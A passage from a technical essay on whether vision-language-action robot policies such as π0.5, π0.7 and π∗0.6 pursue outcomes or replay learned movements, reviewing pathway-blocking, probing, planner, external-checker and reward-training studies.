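The first three policies mostly followed the scene, while the three from Physical Intelligence mostly followed the instruction. The robot almost never went to the requested object's actual location.

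Grant and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing the object's name had no detectable effect on where π0.5's arm ended up. In LIBERO-Object every task ends at the same basket, so the arm's final position is weak evidence of which object it went for. But they also found no effect in LIBERO-Goal, and the shared basket does not explain that result.

π0.5's occasional successes with moved objects raised the question of whether it still had *visual grounding*, the ability to locate in the current image the thing that the instruction names. In a VLA, each word of the instruction and each patch of the image has its own activations, and a mechanism called attention sets how much each one draws on the others. After an object had moved, its name in π0.5 drew on the patches that showed it 6.38 times as much as on an average patch. In four of the other policies, this ratio was between 0.79 and 1.50.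 So π0.5 appeared to locate the moved object, yet usually reached for the old spot. Attention has the same weakness as a probe, though, since it doesn't show that the location affects the movement.

The instruction can influence π0.5's movement by two routes. In the *grounding pathway*, information from the instruction passes to the image patches and then to the action expert. In the *direct pathway*, it passes straight to the action expert. Zhang and colleagues then blocked each pathway in turn, without changing the image or the instruction. If the policy located the object but didn't use its location, blocking the grounding pathway should make no difference. If the direct pathway drove the arm toward the object's old position, blocking it should produce more reaches to the moved object.

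| Pathway blocked, 200 episodes each | Closed on the moved object | Closed at its training place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first column leaves out two tasks in which the moved object happened to be at a position used in training for another task, because a shortcut could have led the arm there. This is why the column starts at 29 instead of about 42, and why successful episodes can outnumber counted reaches.

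Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated the reaches, so π0.5 uses the object's current location. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled them, so that pathway normally suppresses reaches toward the current location. Blocking both nearly eliminated the reaches, which shows that the extra ones depended on the grounding pathway.

In the original scenes, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked. In a larger repeat with the grounding pathway blocked, it reached the object in 213 of 250. Either pathway is usually enough when nothing has moved, so the demonstrations put little pressure on the policy to favour one over the other, as with the cup that never moves.

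Zhang and colleagues also tested what information the direct pathway carries by giving it a different instruction from the one the image patches received. In the orange juice task, 16 of the gripper's 50 first closes were then at the spot where the object named in the direct pathway's instruction had stood in training. None were there when the direct pathway received the original instruction or nothing.

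These results support a mixture of target tracking and retrieval. The grounding pathway steers the arm to the object's current location. The direct pathway retrieves a remembered place, which is stimulus-response control with the instruction as the stimulus. Both contribute to the same movement, but after a swap the arm usually goes to the remembered place. Blocking a pathway inserts no recorded movement, so the objection to injecting late activations does not apply here. The policy had to compute the additional reaches from the current scene.

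The researchers then used the two effects to correct the policy as it ran:

$$\tilde v=v+a\,v_g-b\,v_d$$

- $v$ is the adjustment that flow matching would normally make to the movement at each step, and $\tilde v$ is the corrected one.
- $v_g$ is the part of $v$ that disappears when the main camera's patches can't draw on the names of objects.
- $v_d$ is the part that disappears when the direct pathway is blocked.
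- $a$ and $b$ set the strength of each correction, and were 5 and 1.

Over all ten LIBERO-Object tasks with swapped objects, the share of runs in which the gripper first closed on the right object rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The policy's weights stayed the same, so it already had the skills to complete these tasks. The policy reached for the milk in 46 of 50 runs, up from none. Results for the barbecue sauce did not improve, and its name did not single it out in the image, so the same failure can have different causes for different objects.

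This also helps explain the limits of Fang, Feng and colleagues' method, which amplifies the effect of the whole instruction. Amplifying both pathways can strengthen the pull toward the object's old location. With the alphabet soup, their method lowered reaches for the soup from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

Whether a policy reaches a moved target also depends on how far the target has moved. In LIBERO-Goal, the unmodified π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 cm but only 24% of those that had moved more than 30 cm. This is consistent with Grant and colleagues' control runs, in which the physical arm followed objects over 10 to 15 cm. A test with small displacements could therefore make a policy look like a pure tracker, and one with large displacements like a pure replayer.

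The evidence for a mixture comes from one policy in simulation. In π0, blocking either pathway produced no counted reaches to moved objects. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) swapped activations between matched runs and found something similar to the grounding pathway in three VLAs. Activations at the noun in the instruction encode which object to pick up, and deeper layers encode where that object is. The swaps took place only at the start of an episode, when both objects were in view and the robot was in the same state in both runs. They therefore show how a policy chooses where to go, but not what happens in the network after a grasp succeeds or fails.

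### Signals for progress, speed and consequences

To pursue an outcome, a policy needs some way of registering how far it has got. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained probes on π0.5 to predict how much of a task remained, using only successful runs. The quantity they predicted was

$$\zeta_t=1-\frac{t}{T}$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the length of the run, so $\zeta_t$ falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. During a new run, a monitor raises an alarm when the probe's estimate lags too far behind that of a typical successful run. A monitor that guessed would give a failed run a higher alarm score than a successful one half the time. Theirs did so about 79% of the time in simulation and 78% on real tasks.

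The activations therefore contain something related to progress, but the probe's label is just elapsed time. In clean demonstrations the arm's pose predicts elapsed time well, so the probe may be decoding the pose, the same cue that seems to send empty-handed robots on to the bin. A good test would be a missed grasp followed by a smooth trip to the bin. If the probe decodes the pose, its estimate should advance as usual. If the estimate lags, the activations reflect the failure even though the arm carried on. In either case the readout would not be controlling the movement, and a monitor only reads the signal.

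In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons in OpenVLA whose output resembled that of particular words. They picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons associated with fast or slow movement and forced them to a fixed level during ten LIBERO-Long tasks. On average, the gripper moved 27.73% further with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. This is surprising because the robot training data didn't label actions with their meanings in words. The experiment shows that these neurons affect how the robot moves, but not whether it has a goal, since a robot could carry a cup quickly or slowly either way.

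Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, come closer to what outcome pursuit requires. They point out that most probes ask about the present, such as where an object is, whereas a decision depends on what an action would lead to. Their probe has to predict that:

$$\psi(F_u(x))=\langle\lambda(x),\gamma_\psi(u)\rangle$$

- $x$ is the current state of the robot and its surroundings.
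- $u$ is a sequence of actions that the robot might take, and $F_u(x)$ is the state that would follow.
- $\psi$ is the quantity of interest, such as the height of a cup.
- $\lambda(x)$ is the policy's activations.
- $\gamma_\psi(u)$ is a set of weights that depends on the actions, and the angle brackets stand for a weighted sum.

Jeong and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, activations exist that satisfy this equation as closely as one likes. The proof does not show that training produces them. They also tested OpenVLA-OFT, where simple linear probes and steering were competitive with more flexible methods.

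Even a perfect result would not show that the policy predicts consequences. Suppose the gripper is 10 cm above the table and the candidate action would raise it by 5 cm. If the activations contain only the current height and a constant, (10, 1), the experimenter's weights (1, 5) still give the correct new height, 10 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 15 cm. The effect of the action comes from those weights, not from the policy. Predicting whether a grip will hold would be stronger evidence, because that takes more than adding a known displacement to a known position.

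According to Grant and colleagues, Molinari and others used probes to find the structure of a world model in OpenVLA. The caution that applied to Richens and colleagues' theorem also applies to this work.

### Looking for a represented result

None of these experiments found an internal representation of an outcome driving the robot's actions. Researchers changed the robot's behavior by altering signals that represent a place, a speed or a choice of task. They have so far mainly decoded the signals closest to representing an outcome, those for progress and future states, without showing that these signals affect behavior.

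This is only weak evidence that no such representation exists. A probe can find only what someone thought to label, and the representation of a result might be spread over many features. When Grant and colleagues switched off single features associated with concepts such as "open" or "bowl", task success did not change in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, which suggests that the networks store much of this information several times over. Most of the experiments also used policies fine-tuned on narrow sets of demonstrations, and such policies have the least need to represent results.

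Grant and colleagues' method of replacing an instruction with a pattern of numbers could provide a better test. An experimenter could take the pattern for "put the block on the square" from runs in which the robot sweeps the block there, then add it, with a filler instruction, in the earlier scene with a fence in front of the square and a tray within reach. If the pattern represents a routine or a place, the robot should push the block into the solid fence. If it represents the result, the robot should use the tray to lift the block over the fence, but have less reason to do so when the fence has a gap.

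The test needs a policy that can produce the same result in more than one way, which probably excludes most policies fine-tuned on LIBERO. π0.7 would be a better candidate. Grant and colleagues suggest that tools like theirs could help explain whether its new abilities come from combining skills or from a larger store of memorised movements. Researchers need to read and edit the model's activations to do this, so a service that returns only the robot's movements would not be enough.

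## What planners, subgoal images and reward training add

Developers often combine a cloned policy with other parts, such as a planner that supplies the steps or a program that checks the result. Some also train the policy further on the outcomes of its own attempts. The whole robot may then pursue a result that the policy alone does not.

Suppose a robot has to put a mug in a closed cupboard. Where the goal sits depends on the design:

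| Design | What the policy receives | Where the goal sits |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | "Put the mug in the cupboard" | In the instruction, and perhaps in the policy |
| Language planner | "Open the door", then "pick up the mug" | In the planner |
| Subgoal images | A picture of the open door, then one of the mug in the gripper | In the planner, with one step at a time in the picture |
| External check | The full instruction, or a repair such as "stand the mug up" | In the checker's test for a finished task |
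| Reward training | The full instruction and a request for good actions | In the scoring of past attempts, and perhaps in the policy |

### Planners that issue the steps

In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs to follow commands at many levels of detail. A command can name a whole task, a subtask such as "reach for the carrot", a single motion such as "move left", or a point in the camera image. The researchers used other AI models to relabel existing recordings, which turned about 38,000 task labels into nearly two million commands. In one version of the system, a vision-language model acts as the planner. Given an image of the scene and the full task, it generates some reasoning and one command. The VLA follows that command for five time steps before the planner runs again.

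The VLA receives only the command. A command such as "move left and close the gripper" doesn't mention a cupboard, so the VLA can't be working towards a mug in the cupboard. The planner chooses the steps and their order instead. It can also recognise objects for the VLA, by pointing to an object whose name the VLA hasn't learned. Chen and colleagues see an advantage in hiding the task from the VLA, because it then has less opportunity to learn misleading links between tasks and movements.

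π0.7 receives both the overall task and the current step, which comes from a human coach or a learned planner. Ai and colleagues trained the planner to predict the coach's next instruction from the camera images, the task and the instructions so far. On five tasks, including toasting a bagel and unloading an air fryer, the robot did about as well with the planner as with the live coach.

The planner was also trained by imitation, so the four hypotheses apply to it too. It might issue "open the air fryer" because the air fryer is shut, or because that instruction came next in the coaching. A planner that issued the steps in a fixed order could match the coach's instructions as long as every step worked. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by starting with the air fryer already open, or by pushing it shut halfway through.

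A planner also need not be a separate network. π0.6 writes out its next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup", before it generates the movement (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*). Whether the goal belongs to the policy or to the planner therefore depends partly on which parts of the model one counts as the planner.

### The next result as a picture

A subgoal image includes the gripper's position, so it can show a policy how to grip a cupboard handle, a detail missing from the instruction "open the cupboard." For π0.7, a separate model with 14 billion parameters generates these images for up to three cameras, using the current camera images and instruction. It is a version of BAGEL, an existing model for generating and editing images, trained further to predict how a scene would look at the end of a recorded step. The robot requests new images whenever the step changes, or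 after four seconds.

Given a subgoal image, the policy mainly has to work out which movement leads from the current view to the one in the image. Ai and colleagues compare this to an "inverse dynamics" problem. Because π0.7 trained much faster with subgoal images, they included the images in only a quarter of the training examples. The images were critical in the reversed microwave task but made little difference on new short tasks, such as pressing the plunger of a French press.

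This design comes close to outcome pursuit over a few seconds, because an explicit picture of a result helps select the action. But the picture also shows the robot, so a policy could move its gripper to the pictured pose and ignore the mug. That would be a form of target tracking, with the robot's own pose as the target. An experimenter could test for this by editing the image to move the mug but not the arm.

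After a missed grasp, the policy's next move depends on the image generator, which produces a new subgoal image from a view of an empty gripper and a mug on the table. If the new image shows the gripper around the mug, the policy would need to reach again to match it. If it shows an empty gripper at the cupboard, the policy could make the familiar empty-handed trip while following its subgoal perfectly. A success rate doesn't show which kind of image the generator produces.

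### Checking the result from outside

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks results explicitly. Before the first attempt, a vision-language model turns the instruction into a condition for success. While the task policy moves the robot, the model regularly checks whether the scene meets this condition and whether something has gone wrong. If a ring has caught on the tip of a peg, for instance, the model can send the instruction "push the stuck ring down" to a second policy, trained only on recoveries. The model then compares the scene with the initial images to see whether the task policy can start again. If the robot has no suitable repair, or the repair fails, a person demonstrates one.

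On four tasks with physical robots, average success rose from 23.8% to 77.5% after several rounds of collecting data and retraining, and to 87.5% with the recovery skills switched on. Most of the gain came from better training data. The checks contributed to this part of the gain too, because Liu, Cheng and colleagues added successful runs and human demonstrations to the data and left out the parts where the policy failed. On one task, the share of attempts that needed human help fell from 87.5% in the first round to zero in the fourth. In simulation, Recova averaged 78.8% on six sets of LIBERO-PRO tasks, against 71.7% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

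*ReCoVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the VLA unchanged and uses reward in simulation to train a small repair policy for each known type of failure. During a run, a vision-language model identifies the failure from five images taken 15 seconds apart. The matching repair policy then adds corrections to the VLA's movements. Across 60 simulated trials, the success rate rose from 36.7% for the fine-tuned π0.5 to 66.7% for ReCoVLA. On the physical robot, ReCoVLA's success rate was 61.7%.

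Much of that improvement depended on a rule Hu and colleagues wrote into the reward. A repair policy earned credit for moving an object towards its destination only after grasping it. Without such rules about the order of steps, the simulated success rate was 48.3%. So even with reward training, the requirement to grasp before transporting came partly from people.

On Okasha's account of goal-directedness, Recova as a whole can reasonably be said to have a goal. It stores a representation of the desired result, compares it with the scene and acts on the difference. If someone puts the mug in the cupboard while the robot is reaching for it, the check should stop the robot, even if the task policy alone would have taken the mug out and put it back. Even if all the movements were habits, the combined system would still stop or try a repair depending on the result.

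James's criterion also requires a change of means, and these systems are limited by the repairs available to them. When a failure is outside ReCoVLA's catalogue, the system calls no repair policy and the VLA carries on. Recova can call a person, who supplies the new method. Both systems also depend on a vision-language model to judge the scene correctly.

An explicit check has a safety advantage because developers can read and change the success condition. But it can also keep a robot trying when the policy alone would have stopped. If someone is holding a cupboard door shut, a planner or checker might call for another attempt even if the policy has no goal of its own. In a related case, a language model directed Palisade's robot dog.

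### Scoring the robot's own attempts

A small mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike its training data, where a larger mistake is more likely. Practice could supply data from those situations, but a policy that copied its own attempts would learn to repeat its errors. Physical Intelligence therefore developed RECAP, which labels actions as good or bad before the policy learns from them. The company used it to turn π0.6 into π∗0.6.

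The robot attempts a task many times, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct it. People record whether each attempt succeeded. Every time step costs one point and a failure costs a large penalty, so a quick success scores best. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict the remaining score from the camera images and the instruction. For an attempt that will succeed, this is minus the number of steps left. The *advantage* of an action measures how much better things went than the value function had predicted:

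$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1}r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

- $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, which is −1 until the attempt ends.
- $V(o_t)$ is the predicted score from the observation at time $t$ onwards.
- $N$ is the number of steps over which the method judges the action.

Suppose the mug is on the table and the value function predicts that the robot needs 300 more steps to finish. If the robot is holding the mug 50 steps later and the prediction has fallen to 200, the advantage is −50 − 200 + 300 = 50. If the gripper missed and the prediction is still 300 after those 50 steps, the advantage is −50.

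The value function can also show when the mistake behind a failure occurred. Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π∗0.6* (2025), gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter at the wrong angle and later can't insert it. The predicted score should drop at the grasp, before the insertion fails.

Next, RECAP adds "Advantage: positive" to the prompt if the advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive. The policy then learns to predict the recorded actions from all the data, good and bad. When the robot is working, the prompt includes "Advantage: positive". *ExToken* (2026), which presents another way to train VLAs by reward, describes this step as supervised learning, the same kind of training as behaviour cloning.

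Amin and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why it improves the policy. Leaving out the instruction,

$$\pi(a\mid I,o)=\pi(a\mid o)\,\frac{p(I\mid a,o)}{p(I\mid o)}$$

- $\pi(a\mid o)$ is the probability of action $a$ in the data, given observation $o$.
- $I$ is the positive label.
- $p(I\mid a,o)$ is the probability that the action earns that label.
- $p(I\mid o)$ is the average of that probability over all the actions in the data.

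Suppose the robot grips mugs by the handle in 70% of the data and by the rim in 30%. Handle grips get a positive label 20% of the time and rim grips 80%. The policy will then choose the rim about 63% of the time (0.24/(0.24 + 0.14)), even without new demonstrations of rim grips. A grip that never occurs in the data still has zero probability. RECAP therefore depends on chance variation in the policy's movements and on human corrections to discover new methods, which Amin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

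### What changed in π∗0.6

Practice on the robot more than doubled successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. π∗0.6 succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections increased the number folded per hour by 50%.

A smaller experiment by Amin and colleagues is more relevant to goals, because the definition of success changed what the policy did. They laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the policy to fold it incorrectly, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no new demonstrations or corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

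This resembles outcome devaluation, since folds with the collar down had become worthless. But the policy changed only after retraining on 1,200 attempts, whereas Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less without more practice at the lever. The T-shirt experiment shows that results guided the training, but not whether the trained policy uses them.

In videos of π∗0.6, the robot handles some failures. Physical Intelligence describes it picking up several flattened boxes that had stuck together and putting the extra ones back, or refolding a box after a mistake. The robot could have learned these corrections from people, because each round of training for box assembly included 360 attempts with human interventions. The published success rates also don't show whether the policy misses less often or recovers better after a miss.

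Better supervised training can reduce failures too. Physical Intelligence added laundry data from the company Weave when pretraining a version of π0.6, then fine-tuned it by supervised learning. Streaks of two or more missed grasps became 42% less common per load of laundry, and human interventions halved. A decline in repeated misses therefore does not by itself show that a policy was trained with rewards.

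### More attempts after a failure

In *RoboHarness-RL*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared imitation and reward training on a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, that controls simulated robots by calling software tools to locate objects, suggest grasps and move the arm. Unlike a VLA, the model does not produce motor commands itself. It first learned to imitate successful runs by GPT-6 Astra and then practised with a reward for completing tasks. The reward training raised its success rate on LIBERO-PRO tasks from 57.8% to 73.3%.

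Both versions failed from 183 of the starting states. In those episodes, the reward-trained version averaged 3.2 pick-and-place attempts and 2.9 grasp locations, compared with 2.4 attempts and 2.2 locations for the imitation-trained version. Both therefore tried about 0.9 grasp locations per attempt. Reward training seems to have made the model more persistent without making it more likely to change its grasp from one attempt to the next.

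The reward itself may explain some of the extra attempts. It penalised the model, by up to half the reward for success, for making many more queries without moving the robot after a check had shown that the task was unfinished. A model could learn from this to keep moving the robot after such a check, whether or not it represented the result.

Other comparisons suggest that reward training did improve responses to failure. In 428 pairs of LIBERO-PRO episodes where both versions received a message that an action had failed, the imitation-trained version succeeded in 42.5% and the reward-trained version in 57.5%. On one task, putting the left moka pot on a stove, GPT-6 Astra had failed in all 21 attempts, so the imitation data contained no successful examples. The imitation-trained version failed all ten of its test episodes on this task, while the reward-trained version succeeded in seven.

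That is good evidence that reward training can achieve results that cloning had no successful example of. It is weaker evidence about VLAs, because the model's input lists its earlier failed actions and their causes, and most cloned policies lack such a list. When Li, Liu and colleagues removed both this list and the summaries of older steps, success on 240 LIBERO-PRO episodes fell from 75.4% to 41.7%.

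### Learning from failures by labelling them

π0.7 uses the cloning formula, but its data include failures and runs that π∗0.6 made during reward training. To keep the model from copying the bad runs when it should do well, Ai and colleagues added labels to the prompt. These give the length of the episode, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in the current segment, such as missing a grasp. People provide the scores and mark the mistakes. When the robot is working, the prompt always asks for quality 5, no mistakes and a fairly fast pace.

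With this training, π0.7 matched the separate versions of π∗0.6 on laundry, espresso and box building, and was faster on varied laundry and boxes. Ai and colleagues also trained one version without the labels and another without the runs from earlier models. Both did worse on all the tasks, especially in successes per hour.

In another experiment, the researchers trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the laundry recordings, once with labels and once without for each set. The models with labels kept improving as the researchers added worse recordings, while those without labels could get worse.

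The labels weaken the sceptical argument from the training objective. The objective still scores only the predicted action, but the prompt now includes information about how the attempt went, so a network can predict actions better if it learns which movements tend to end in mistakes. What it learns could be shallow, such as a link between hesitant movements and missed grasps. Still, training with these labels favours networks that distinguish actions by their results, which training on clean demonstrations does not.

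Some policies combine imitation and reward training, which makes "imitation-trained" and "reward-trained" hard to tell apart. RECAP gets its labels from a value function and π0.7 gets most of its labels from people, but both learn by predicting recorded actions. π0.7 also copies the behaviour of a policy already improved by reward training. Generalist's GEN-1 was trained with reinforcement learning after its pretraining.

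An experimenter could prompt π0.7 with labels for quality 1 and a mistake. If it then fumbled the grasp, the labels would clearly control its behaviour. The preference for success would then lie in the prompt rather than the network, because the same weights could produce success or failure on request.

### Whether reward training creates goal pursuit

Reward can strengthen a response to a cue just as it can strengthen an action chosen for its result. The rats that formed lever-pressing habits, for example, had learned through reward. Training a policy with reward instead of cloning therefore does not ensure that it chooses actions for their results, even though results determine its score.

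The mug example shows how this could happen in RECAP. The scoring favours rim grips because they have worked. The value function is not used while the robot is working, and the policy may have learned only to grip mugs by the rim. If someone greases the rim, a policy with this habit will keep slipping, whereas one that pursues the result should go back to the handle.

The claim that cloning cannot produce goal pursuit is also unproven, because a policy may need to represent results to predict what purposeful demonstrators will do. Reward training has a practical advantage because it exposes the policy to its own failures and scores what it does next. But a developer could also include failures in training through human corrections or labelled failures, as Recova and π0.7 do.

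A fair comparison would start from one cloned policy with a memory and collect one set of attempts. One copy would learn from the attempts with labels based on their results, and another would imitate only the successful ones. Amin and colleagues came close to this by comparing RECAP with advantage-weighted regression, which gives good actions more weight in ordinary imitation. On the same laundry data, the weighted version reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly than RECAP. They measured speed and success but did not test whether either policy changed its method when the usual one stopped working.

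Both copies should therefore be tested with the slipping mug and with the control, in which the first grip holds. The attempts used for training must not include any switch from one grip to the other after a slip, or reward could teach the switch as a response to slipping. If only the reward-trained copy changed grip because the first one had failed, that would be the first good evidence that reward had added goal pursuit. If both copies changed grip for that reason, cloning would have been enough to produce the behavior.
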